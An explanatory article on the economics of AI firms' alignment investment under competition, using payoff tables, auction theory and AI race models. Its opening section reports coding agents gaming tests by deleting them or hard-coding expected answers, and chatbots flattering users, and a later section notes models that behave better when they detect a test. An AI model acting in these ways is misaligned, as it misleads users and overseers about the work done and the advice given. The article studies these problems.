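# Firms' incentives to invest in AI alignment when rivals' systems may be more valuable

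## What does alignment investment buy a firm, and why do rivals matter?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developer and users intend, including when nobody checks. A firm's alignment investment is the money, staff, computing power or time it devotes to improving alignment. Many economics papers call this safety investment. For the few companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the return on this investment depends partly on what the others build. Economists and AI researchers have modeled how much firms choose to invest, but their results conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about which firm wins customers and why.

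### A coding agent that cheats and a chatbot that flatters

Coding agents are programs that write and repair software with little supervision. Developers usually judge their work by running automated tests on the code. An agent can pass these tests by doing the job, or it can cheat by deleting a test or writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers without computing anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents programming problems with a deliberately faulty test and an explicit rule against altering tests or special-casing their inputs. An honest agent would solve the problem and fail the faulty test, or stop and report it. But submissions were automatically labelled "accepted" only if they passed the visible tests, so an honest agent that submitted its solution was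 rejected.

Something similar seems to happen when nobody has planted a bad test. In *SpecBench* (2026), a set of longer programming jobs, the leading agents all did very well on visible tests and worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as cheating, which is probably too harsh, because smaller models had larger gaps and incompetence would explain that about as well as cheating. Either way, the customers with the biggest jobs get the least reliable work, and they are the least able to read all the code themselves.

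Alignment investment against this sort of cheating can be mundane. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes developers who used an automated review to look for shortcuts in their agents' behaviour during training tasks, then built a monitor to catch them. In about 4% of runs, the agent had retrieved an existing solution instead of working out the repair. Those runs passed 72% of the time, well above the baseline. Blocking the shortcut may therefore lower a firm's headline score while improving its product.

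Flattery is a different kind of problem because customers like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models supported the writer in 51% of cases. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some people read responses from a flattering model, or chatted with one, about a personal conflict. They came away surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

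Flattery is misalignment on the definition above even if users are happy with it, because people who ask for advice usually want an outside opinion, and a system that only agrees with them doesn't supply one. Alignment investment can make one product easier to sell and another harder. A customer who finds out that an agent faked its tests knows that the software doesn't work, and would presumably pay for an agent that doesn't fake them, but a customer of a flattering chatbot may never notice that anything is missing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb flattery, though they measured users' stated intentions after a short exchange, not subscriptions.

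### What a firm gains and what it gives up

The most direct gain from investing in alignment is a more useful product. A system that does what people intend also causes fewer accidents, so the firm faces fewer refunds and lawsuits. Over time, the firm can build a reputation for reliability, which helps it win corporate customers, deal with regulators and hire engineers. Investing in alignment also lowers the chance of a disaster, such as a developer losing control of its system, which could ruin the firm and seriously harm many other people.

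Some of these gains go to others. A firm that lowers the chance of disaster pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors. Firms can also share the effects of reputation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. If the public blames the technology rather than the maker, one firm's accident reduces its rivals' sales as well.

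However, reviewing an agent's runs takes staff away from building new features, and safety tests use chips that could be training the next model. For a firm with close rivals, the delay often hurts most, because customers can buy from someone else during testing. A week of testing also reveals less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. As of February 2026, most risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

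### How one firm's choice depends on another's

An invented example shows how a rival can change a firm's incentive to invest in alignment. Two firms, A and B, share a market worth $12 million, and each decides whether to invest. Investing costs $1 million and saves the firm an expected $2 million in accident and lawsuit costs. It also delays release, so if only one firm invests, its rival gets to market first and takes $3 million of revenue from it. The table gives each firm's profit in millions of dollars.

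| | B invests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| **A skips** | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A firm's best response is the choice that earns it the most, given what its rivals choose. If B invests, A earns 5 by investing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 2 by investing and 4 by skipping. A's best response is to skip in both cases, and since the firms are alike, so is B's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every firm's choice is a best response to the others. The only equilibrium here is for both firms to skip, which earns them 4 each. They would earn 5 each if both invested, but neither can bring that about alone, and if they agreed to invest, each would gain 2 by breaking the agreement.

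If the $3 million did not move between the firms, investing would earn a firm $5 million and skipping would earn it $4 million, whatever its rival did, so A could ignore B. If customers could instead recognise the better-aligned system and switch to it, the $3 million would go to the firm that invests. A firm that invested while its rival skipped would then earn $8 million and the rival $1 million, and the only equilibrium would be for both to invest. The engineering, its cost and the accidents it prevents are the same in all three cases. Apart from any revenue that moves between the firms, investing is worth $1 million to a firm ($2 million saved less $1 million spent), so a firm skips exactly when skipping would win it more than $1 million of its rival's revenue.

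Real firms choose how much to invest, and a firm's best amount can rise or fall as its rival invests more. The example also leaves out everyone except the two firms. Suppose each firm that skips the investment causes another $5 million of expected harm to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside the decision that the decider does not count. It doesn't change the numbers in the table, so both firms still skip, and the public bears $10 million of expected harm. Liability, the part of the harm from its system that a firm has to pay for, can make the firm count some of that cost. In this example, a court that charged a firm more than $2 million of the $5 million would make investing the best response again.

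The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a firm gives up to make a system more aligned. An alignment windfall is alignment investment that also raises the firm's profit. The example suggests that the same technique can be a windfall or not depending on how much revenue moves between the firms, though people tend to talk as if each technique were simply a tax or a windfall. When no revenue moves, the tax is $1 million and the saving is $2 million, so the investment is a windfall. When the faster firm takes $3 million from the slower one, the tax on the same work rises to $4 million and the investment is no longer a windfall.

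The standard real-world example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its responses. It made chatbots less likely to produce dangerous material and much more pleasant to use, so firms adopted it without outside pressure. Yet it benefits firms by giving people responses they rate highly, and Cheng and colleagues point out that users' approval can reinforce flattery in the model.

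### Two meanings of "more valuable"

A firm that worries that a rival's system "may be more valuable" could mean that customers will prefer the rival's system and pay for it, or that the world would be better off, in the firm's own judgment, if the rival won. Customers can easily find a flattering chatbot more valuable than a competitor's system, even if the competitor considers it less valuable because of what it does to people.

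How much a firm values winning depends on whether it cares only about profit or also about public benefit. Suppose the leading firm earns $9 million and the other firm earns $3 million. To a firm that cares only about profit, leading is worth $6 million. Now suppose a firm values a dollar of public benefit as much as a dollar of its own profit. If it believes its rival's system would do $6 million more good than its own, leading is worth nothing to it. If it believes the rival's system would do $6 million less good, leading is worth $12 million. Such a firm may therefore race harder against a competitor it distrusts than a purely selfish firm would.

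Even the commercial meaning is hard to pin down in practice. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports on a week of blind votes, November 9 to 15, at the comparison site Arena. Users ranked two Google models first and second, Gemini 4 Carbon and the older Gemini 4 Argon, which were four points apart and effectively tied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth. Voters thus preferred Argon to Opus 5.5, although Argon had done worse on the tasks tested by Artificial Analysis (2026), whose composite of coding, science, knowledge work and general tasks scored Argon 50 and Opus 5.5 58 at the end of October.

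The lead also changes hands quickly. At the start of September 2026 Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). On September 9 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied an Anthropic model for first place, Artificial Analysis (2026) found. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led a revised version of the index on October 27. Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it the next day with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although Google had opened the model only to selected users. By November 10 Anthropic had regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2, according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026). On November 18 Fable 5.2 still led, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Gemini 4 Neon. Neon was Google's fourth release in seven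 weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Carbon held first place on the index for less than two weeks, so it would never have led if Google had delayed its release by another two weeks for alignment work. Leading an index isn't the same as earning revenue, and many customers don't switch suppliers every time the ranking changes. But a firm that sets its alignment budget months before release has very little idea whether its system will rank above or below its rivals'.

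### Does competition erode safety or reward it?

People who think about this informally tend to hold one of two opposite views. The more familiar one is that the race to release more capable models will push firms to skimp on testing. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) describes an audience member raising this worry at a panel discussion in Chicago. The payoff table above reflects this view, with revenue going to whoever ships first, and a family of race models formalizes it. The opposite view is that customers don't want agents that fake their tests, so a firm that neglects alignment loses customers, at least if they can tell the difference.

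Rinehart sides with the optimists, but for a somewhat different reason. Competition to release models, Rinehart argues, has also pushed firms to build better tools for aligning them. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other misbehaviour, while a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of such auditors that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Over 2025, the misalignment Petri measured fell substantially, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as the models became more capable.

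That is evidence against the gloomiest version of the worry, since these firms' scores improved while they competed hard all year. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Elon Musk's xAI faced the same pressure in the same market, yet Rinehart calls it "a different story altogether". The scores also come from a test, and a model that can detect a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Rinehart grants that nothing guarantees the trend will last as capabilities grow.

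## How much should a firm invest if a rival may have the better system?

If customers prefer a rival's system, a firm has paid for its alignment work and sells nothing. The benchmark model below calculates how much this risk should reduce the firm's alignment budget. The model is an original illustration with invented numbers, but its central assumption and most of its properties come from the economics of auctions and innovation.

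### The winner earns its lead

Each firm chooses an alignment investment, a, at a cost of c(a). Its system is then worth v(a), the value that alignment adds, plus luck to customers. Luck is everything else about the system that the firm can't foresee when it sets the budget, such as a training run that goes unusually well. Customers can see which system is worth most, and they all buy it. The firm that makes it earns the difference in value between that system and the next best one, and the other firms earn nothing.

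Price competition limits what the firm with the better system can charge. Suppose A's system is worth $12 million to customers, B's is worth $9 million, and neither costs anything to run. B would cut its price almost to zero rather than lose every sale, so customers can always get $9 million of value nearly free. A can therefore charge at most $3 million without losing them. It earns that $3 million, and customers keep the other $9 million of value.

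If A makes its system worth $13 million, it earns $4 million, so it collects the whole improvement. If B improves from $9 million to $10 million, B still sells nothing. An extra dollar of value is therefore worth a dollar to the firm with the best system and zero to any other. A firm that doesn't yet know which it will be should multiply by the probability, and go on investing until

P(best) × v′(a) = c′(a)

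where v′(a) is the value that a little more alignment adds and c′(a) is what it costs. A firm that is sure to have the best system counts the full value of its alignment work, and a firm with a 50% chance counts half.

It may look as if the formula has forgotten something, because extra alignment can also turn a loser into a winner. But a firm that only just overtakes its rival has a margin of almost nothing, so that switch adds nothing to the sum. (A fixed prize, which goes whole to the winner however small its lead, would change this.)

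*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed the margin rule for sealed-bid auctions, under which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An open auction ends in much the same way, since the price stops rising when the last rival drops out. In the AI market, the firms are the bidders and the customers take the seller's place. Each firm's bid is the benefit it leaves customers after they pay its price, and the winner has to offer only as much as the runner-up could.

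### Society applies the same discount

In the benchmark model, society should discount an investment in alignment by the same probability as the firm does, because alignment has no value in a system that nobody uses. The discount is therefore not a market failure, even though the fear of losing makes each firm spend less.

Quint (2023), in *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, a lecture at the University of Tokyo, makes the argument by adding up how one bidder's choice affects everyone else. If B, in the example above, improves its system from $9 million to $14 million, B wins and earns $2 million, while A loses the $3 million it was earning. Customers keep $12 million instead of $9 million, because A's system is now the runner-up. A's loss and the customers' gain cancel, so society gains the same $2 million as B, which matches the increase in the value of the best available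 system from $12 million to $14 million. If B had improved only to $10 million, customers would have gained $1 million at A's expense, and neither B nor society would have gained anything.

Quint traces the general result to William Rogerson, who showed in 1992 that auctions of this type reward investment correctly as well as allocating the goods correctly. *Symmetric Equilibrium in Pre-Auction Investment* (Quint and Kojima, 2024) goes further, using a model in which bidders for internet advertising slots invest beforehand. The model includes the sale of a single item as a special case. When one bidder changes its investment, its profit always changes by the same amount as a quantity that is the same for all bidders. If the seller sets no artificial minimum price, that quantity is, up to a constant, total surplus, which is the value of what the winners get minus everyone's investment costs.

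In an equilibrium, then, no single firm could raise total surplus by changing its budget, though two firms might raise it by changing theirs together.

### Two firms and three amounts of luck

Let v(a) = 10a and c(a) = 5a², in millions of dollars. Then v′(a) = 10 and c′(a) = 10a, so the rule reduces to a = P(best). A firm certain to win would invest 1. With two firms, the probabilities of being best add up to 1, so in any equilibrium the two investments also add up to 1. Only the split between the firms remains to be determined.

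How much a firm should invest depends on how much luck affects which system is better. Suppose luck is normally distributed, and let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two firms' luck. If firm 1 invests a₁ and firm 2 invests a₂, firm 1 has the better system with probability Φ(10(a₁ − a₂)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A firm that invests 1 against a rival that invests nothing has an expected lead of 10. It ends up with the worse system 16% of the time when σ is 10, about 2% of the time when σ is 5, and about three times in 100,000 when σ is 2.5.

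The table gives the equilibria in which neither firm randomises. Customers keep the value of the second-best system, as in the example above.

| σ | Investments | Firms' expected profits | Customers keep | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.74 and 2.74 | 1.01 | 6.49 |
| 5, even | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.74 and 0.74 | 3.01 | 4.49 |
| 5, lopsided | 0.97 and 0.03 | 4.75 and 0.05 | 0.24 | 5.05 |
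| 2.5 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 5.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

At σ = 10 the firms split the investment evenly, and no other pair of budgets would give a higher total surplus. The total is also higher than in the other rows because customers get the better system, and when the systems' values are very uncertain, the better of the two is usually well above average.

The lopsided equilibria come from a feedback loop. A firm that invests less than its rival is less likely to win, so its alignment work is worth less to it, and it cuts its investment further. Economists call such investments strategic substitutes: the more one firm invests, the less the other gains from investing. When luck plays a large role, the feedback is weak. If one firm raises its investment to 0.51 at σ = 10, the other's best response is about 0.493, the first then returns to about 0.504, and the disturbance dies out. At σ = 5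 the disturbance grows. The best response to 0.51 is 0.46, the best response to that is 0.64, and the next two are 0.18 and 0.94. The firms end up near 0.97 and 0.03. The even split is still an equilibrium at σ = 5, because neither firm gains by changing its investment if the other doesn't, but it is unstable.

At σ = 2.5, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to invest 0.5. Each would spend 1.25 and earn an expected margin of only 1.00, because their systems would nearly always be close in value. Either firm could avoid the loss by investing 0.97 or 0.03 instead. With these functions, equilibria in which one firm invests more than the other appear once σ falls below about 8, and the equilibrium in which both always invest the same amount disappears below about 4. At σ = 2.5 there is also an equilibrium in which each firm invests either about 0.27 or about 0.73 with equal probability,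 but it yields a total surplus of only 3.64. Quint and Kojima prove that a symmetric equilibrium with randomising is always inefficient in their setting. Here it is inefficient because sometimes both firms invest heavily and sometimes neither does.

*Investment decisions under first and second price auctions* (King, Welling and McAfee, 1992) covers the extreme case in which luck plays no part. Under Vickrey's rule, one bidder invests the efficient amount and the other invests nothing, as in the bottom row of the table.

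At σ = 5, total surplus, the standard measure of efficiency, is higher when one firm does nearly all the alignment work than when the two firms split it evenly (5.05 against 4.49). But the leading firm takes almost all of that surplus, and customers keep 0.24, compared with 3.01 under the even split. Anyone who cares more about users than about shareholders would therefore prefer the even split.

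Whether an uneven split of investment is efficient depends on both luck and how quickly the returns to extra investment fall. Quint and Kojima give two examples in which two bidders' values are each either 0 or 1. In the first, investing 3/16 gives a bidder a 50% chance of the high value, and investing 1/2 guarantees it. In equilibrium each bidder invests 3/16, for a surplus of 3/8, though a single bidder investing 1/2 would produce a surplus of 1/2. In the second, investing 1/8 gives a 50% chance, but investing 1/2 gives only an 80% chance. The equilibrium, an even split, is then the best possible arrangement because returns fall steeply when the investment is concentrated in one bidder.

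### A rival with a head start

So far the two firms have differed only in how much they invest, but often one also has more chips or a stronger base model and expects to lead for reasons unrelated to alignment. Suppose σ is 10 and the rival starts with an advantage of 5, half of what a full alignment investment would add. If both firms still invested 0.5, the weaker firm would have a 31% chance of winning. With that chance it should invest less, which lowers its chance further and encourages its rival to invest more. Investment settles at about 0.10 for the weaker firm and 0.90 for its rival, so a moderate handicap cuts the weaker firm's alignment investment by four fifths.

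This is also efficient by the model's standard, but the weaker firm wins one time in ten, and customers then adopt a system that the firm made very little effort to align. The model includes the product's lower value but not any harm to people outside the sale.

Adding competitors also tends to reduce how much each firm invests. Quint and Kojima show that when each bidder chooses a single level of spending, and all choose the same level without randomising, that level never rises as more bidders enter. With ten equal firms and enough luck to keep them equal, each firm in the benchmark has a 10% chance of having the best system and invests 0.1.

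First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands several times in the autumn of 2026, as it would if σ were large. But part of that turnover comes from firms releasing at different times, so the uncertainty at any one moment may be smaller than it looks. Of the cases in the table, the leading developers seem nearer to the even one. A developer that has been well behind them for a year is in roughly the position of the firm that invests 0.10, and in this model it has little commercial reason to invest more.

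### When the winner cannot collect the whole gain

The claim that the discount isn't underinvestment assumes that the winner collects its entire margin. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models a case where it doesn't. Firms run research projects that either succeed or fail, and a firm earns a rent, R, only if it is the sole innovator. If two firms succeed, price competition passes the whole benefit to consumers.

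An extra project therefore pays only if every other project fails. A planner would reason the same way, since a second success adds nothing to the first. The two differ only in the gain they count, which is R for the firm and the full benefit to consumers from the innovation for the planner. Sah and Stiglitz argue that R is normally smaller, at least for inventions that cut costs, so the market runs too few projects.

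This doesn't happen in the benchmark, because the winner sells to everyone at a price equal to the full margin. Real prices are less precise, and a flat subscription priced for an average user leaves heavy users with much of the benefit. If the winner collected only 60% of its margin, the rule would become 0.6 × P(best) × v′(a) = c′(a), and two equal firms at σ = 10 would invest 0.3 each, below the social optimum of 0.5. This underinvestment comes from the 40% of the margin that the winner doesn't collect, not from the chance of losing to a better rival.

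Sah and Stiglitz also found that the number of firms doesn't affect how many projects the market runs. If two projects each have a 50% chance of success, a third matters only in the 25% of cases where both fail, whether one firm owns the first two or two firms own one each. The number of firms does affect who benefits. A single owner collects the rent whenever at least one project succeeds, which is 75% of the time. With two owners, a firm collects the rent only when exactly one project succeeds, which is 50% of the time. In another 25% of cases both succeed and consumers get all the benefit.

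Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) point out in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* that this result depends on fierce price competition. It fails in a cartel, and also when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, because a second successful firm can then still make money. Computing power limits how many customers an AI developer can serve, so prices may well stay above cost when two systems are equally good. A firm with the second-best system would then earn something on its alignment work, and the benchmark would understate its incentive to invest.

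Firms sometimes have to make an offer without knowing how good the rival's is. A bank that asks three developers for sealed quotes runs something closer to a first-price auction, in which the winner is held to its own offer. *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena and Cantillon, 2000) found that firms tend to underinvest in this format. If rivals can see that a firm has improved, they bid more aggressively, which takes away part of the reward. The proof needs somewhat restrictive assumptions about costs, according to *Investments in First-Price and Second-Price Procurement Auctions* (Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci, 2026). If rivals can't see the investment, they can't react to it, and Quint and Kojima find the same even equilibrium under both formats. A developer that publishes its alignment work could therefore face sharper competition for contracts, though it may also need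 to publish to convince customers that the work exists.

Sealed quotes have a larger effect on the case without luck, where King and colleagues show that both bidders randomise. With the benchmark's functions, each firm would choose its investment uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Total surplus would average 3.33 instead of 5.00, but customers would keep all of it, whereas under the margin rule they would keep none. Customers therefore have good reason to ask for sealed quotes, even though doing so wastes alignment spending.

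### When the firm cares what the rival's system does

In the benchmark, a firm stops caring about the outcome once it loses, but a firm that values public benefit as well as sales still cares which system wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a forum post based largely on joint work with Nuño Sempere, considers such a firm. In its scenario, two developers of a transformative system each divide a fixed budget between alignment and capability (how powerful the system is), and the first to deploy determines the outcome.

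Write f for the chance that the firm deploys first, s₁ for the chance that its system is aligned if it does, and s₂ for the same chance at the rival. A misaligned system is worth 0. An aligned system is worth a to the firm if the firm built it and b if the rival did, with b smaller than a. (In this model a is a payoff, no longer an investment.) The firm's expected payoff is

f·a·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂

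Now let the firm move a little of its budget from alignment to capability. Its chance of winning rises by f′ and the chance that its system is aligned changes by s₁′, which is negative. Nothing changes at the rival. The expected payoff changes by

f·a·s₁′ + f′·(a·s₁ − b·s₂)

The first term is the benchmark rule, which is the chance of winning times the value of the alignment that the firm gives up. The second term is what the firm gains by changing who wins. The benchmark has no such term because a firm in that case overtakes its rival at the point where the two systems are equally valuable. Here, a firm can overtake a rival whose system it considers far worse or far better than its own.

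The shift is worth making if the sum is positive. Dividing by f′·a·s₁ and rearranging gives the post's condition:

(−s₁′/s₁) ÷ (f′/f) < 1 − (b·s₂)/(a·s₁)

The left side is the percentage fall in the chance of alignment for each one percent increase in the chance of winning. The right side is the share of value, as the firm judges it, that the firm would lose if the rival won instead.

Suppose the firm has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being aligned, the rival has a 60% chance of being aligned, a is 10 and b is 8. The firm's own win is then worth 8 and the rival's 4.8, so the right side is 0.4. If moving some engineers raised the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, a relative gain of 4%, and lowered the chance of alignment from 80% to 78.4%, a relative loss of 2%, the ratio of loss to gain would be 0.5. This is above 0.4, so the expected payoff would fall, from 6.40 to 6.38.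 If the chance of alignment fell only to 79.2%, the ratio would be 0.25 and the payoff would rise to 6.42.

If a firm sees no value in a rival's success, b = 0 and the right side is 1, so the firm cuts alignment whenever the percentage gain in winning is larger than the percentage loss in alignment. A firm should be less willing to cut alignment the more good it expects from its rival.

### Cautious rivals and reckless ones

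If the rival is careful enough, b·s₂ is larger than a·s₁ and the right side of the condition is negative. The left side can't be negative, so the firm should move money from capability to alignment, and it would gain even by lowering its own chance of winning. For example, if the firm's system has a 40% chance of being aligned and the rival's has an 80% chance, with a at 10 and b at 8 as before, the firm's own win is worth 4 to it and the rival's win is worth 6.4.

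This result depends on the firm's preference for its own values as well as on how much safer the rival is, although the post's wording suggests that a much safer rival is enough. If b were only 4, the rival's win would be worth 3.2 to the firm, and the firm would still rather win, even though its system is half as likely to be aligned as the rival's.

The post applies the same condition to a misaligned outcome so bad that the developers' disagreement is small by comparison. Because a and b are measured from that outcome, they become nearly equal, and the right side is close to 1 − s₂/s₁. Two equally careful developers would then have no reason to cut corners against each other, however much they disliked each other's aims.

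It is harder to decide whether the firm should speed up to stop a reckless rival, which spends so heavily on capability that it will probably win and its system will probably be misaligned. The post's first answer to this was wrong. In its example, the firm can move gradually from its current budget to a copy of the rival's. As it does, its chance of winning rises linearly from p to 1/2, and its system's chance of being aligned falls linearly from its present level to the rival's. The firm cares only that the winning system is aligned, so a equals b.

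The post's original answer depended on the chance of winning and the chance of alignment. A commenter found an algebra error, and the post's author agreed. In the corrected version, the firm should shift towards capability only if its chance of winning is below 1/4. How reckless the rival is does not affect this threshold, which seems odd at first.

The firm does good only when it wins, and only to the extent that its system is safer than the rival's, so it wants to maximize its chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage. Copying the rival raises the first and lowers the second. Because the two trade off along a straight line, their product is largest when the firm copies the rival halfway, which uses up half of the advantage, whatever its initial size. Copying the rival fully would raise the firm's chance of winning to 1/2 but leave no advantage, so the firm should stop halfway,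 where its chance of winning is 1/4.

A firm might have a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of alignment, while its rival has a 20% chance of alignment. If the firm keeps its current budget, the winning system will be aligned with probability 26%. If it moves three eighths of the way towards the rival's budget, it wins 25% of the time with a 57.5% chance of alignment, and the probability that the winning system is aligned rises to about 29%. If it copies the rival completely, that probability falls to 20%, which is worse than not racing. A firm that already had a 30% chance of winning should not speed up.

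The threshold is 1/4 when the lines are straight and the firm doesn't mind who wins. A firm that values its own success more than its rival's has a higher threshold. If b is half of a, and the rival's chance of alignment is half the firm's, the threshold becomes 0.30.

### What the race condition leaves out

The post offers its condition as a response to more pessimistic models, starting with one in which the developer that spends more on capability is certain to win. A firm slightly behind can then go from certain defeat to certain victory by moving a little of its budget from alignment to capability, so the firms keep outspending each other on capability until investment in alignment collapses. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model has a similar jump. If the chance of winning instead rises smoothly with spending, sacrificing a little alignment improves the odds only a little, which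 may not be worth it. The benchmark also avoids the jump, because a firm that wins narrowly earns only a small margin.

But the post's model leaves out customers, so nobody pays more for an aligned system. Investing in alignment therefore always lowers a firm's chance of winning, whereas in the benchmark it helps a firm win. The benchmark is probably the better guide for a coding agent that fakes its tests. The post's model suits a technology whose first deployment matters more than any later sale. One commenter objected that even advanced AI may not work like that, because developers compete over many rounds and revenue from each round's more capable product funds the next. On this view, much of the pressure to cut corners comes from short-term revenue, which a model of a single race omits.

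The condition also assumes that the rival does not respond and that the firm's estimates of s₁ and s₂ are accurate. Developers are unlikely to judge their own caution impartially. Suppose two firms each have a 60% chance of building an aligned system, and neither cares which of them wins. If both know this, the right side of the condition is zero and neither cuts its investment in alignment. If each believes that the other's chance is only 30%, the right side is 0.5 for both, and each would accept a 5% fall in its chance of alignment for a 10% rise in its chance of winning. When both do so, neither gains on the other, and whichever wins deploys a system that is less likely to be aligned.

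## When does the prize for winning make firms cut safety?

In the benchmark model, a firm whose system is worth $100,000 more to customers than its rival's earns $100,000. Suppose the winner instead gets a fixed prize of $10 million, such as a government contract that goes to a single supplier. Even the narrowest win is worth $10 million, so a firm in a close contest will give up a lot of safety for a slightly better chance of winning.

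A prize for winning can make firms spend more or less on alignment, depending on how the winner is chosen. If the government picks the best-aligned system, a fixed prize makes close rivals spend more on alignment than in the benchmark. Race models assume that the first firm to finish wins and that alignment work slows a firm down, so the same prize makes firms spend less on it. Most of these models measure safety by the chance that the finished system works without causing a disaster.

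### The highest score wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That system succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (In the inequality from the 2018 forum post, 1 − e is b/a.)

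Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is small, the teams are so close in capability that cutting safety largely decides the race. A team gains little by cutting safety when μ is large, because capability then decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and replacing a rival's success with its own is worth e × s. But with n teams it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

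s = μ/(e × n)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. A team in this position resembles a laboratory that knows its budget and staff but has no idea how hard the problem is.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams therefore choose less safety than strong ones. The most capable team still wins, so the risk of disaster is high only when that team's capability is low.

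In the third case, everyone knows everything, and the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity, e, is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.2. The runner-up would do so because a nearly 20% chance of success is better than a rival's win, which is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up would have to drop to zero to win. If two teams are level, both drop to zero safety and a disaster is certain.

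The table applies the formulas to two teams and gives the probability of disaster.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, each extra piece of information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing has no reason to think that cutting safety would change the result. A team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it cuts safety, but the winner is reckless only if the other team is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the teams only need to be close in capability for the winner to be reckless. With μ = 2, there is a 6% chance that both teams draw a capability below 0.5, but a 44% chance that their capabilities are within 0.5 of each other.

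The last row shows that publishing capabilities can also help. When enmity is moderate and cutting safety matters more than capability, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, but still more dangerous than ignorance.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, and from 33% or 42% to about 67% in the other two cases. The risk can fall when capability mostly decides who wins and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10, it then drops from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

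### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In this model, a team ahead by any margin at all wins for certain, and that jump is why two level teams abandon safety completely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research involves too much luck for this. Their model has two states racing for a military technology and keeps the same payoffs, but the state with the lower score can still win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

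e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is here the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 62% when m is 5, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

The change matters most for rivals who are evenly matched and know it. Each chooses the safety level at which the gain from cutting safety slightly more equals the loss. That level is 2 divided by (enmity × m), capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, it is 22% when m is 10 and 44% when m is 5. Without the jump, even rivals this hostile choose full safety when m is below about 2.2.

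Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a more decisive race is more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or private. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck, although in their simulations the risk also rose steeply as the race became more decisive.

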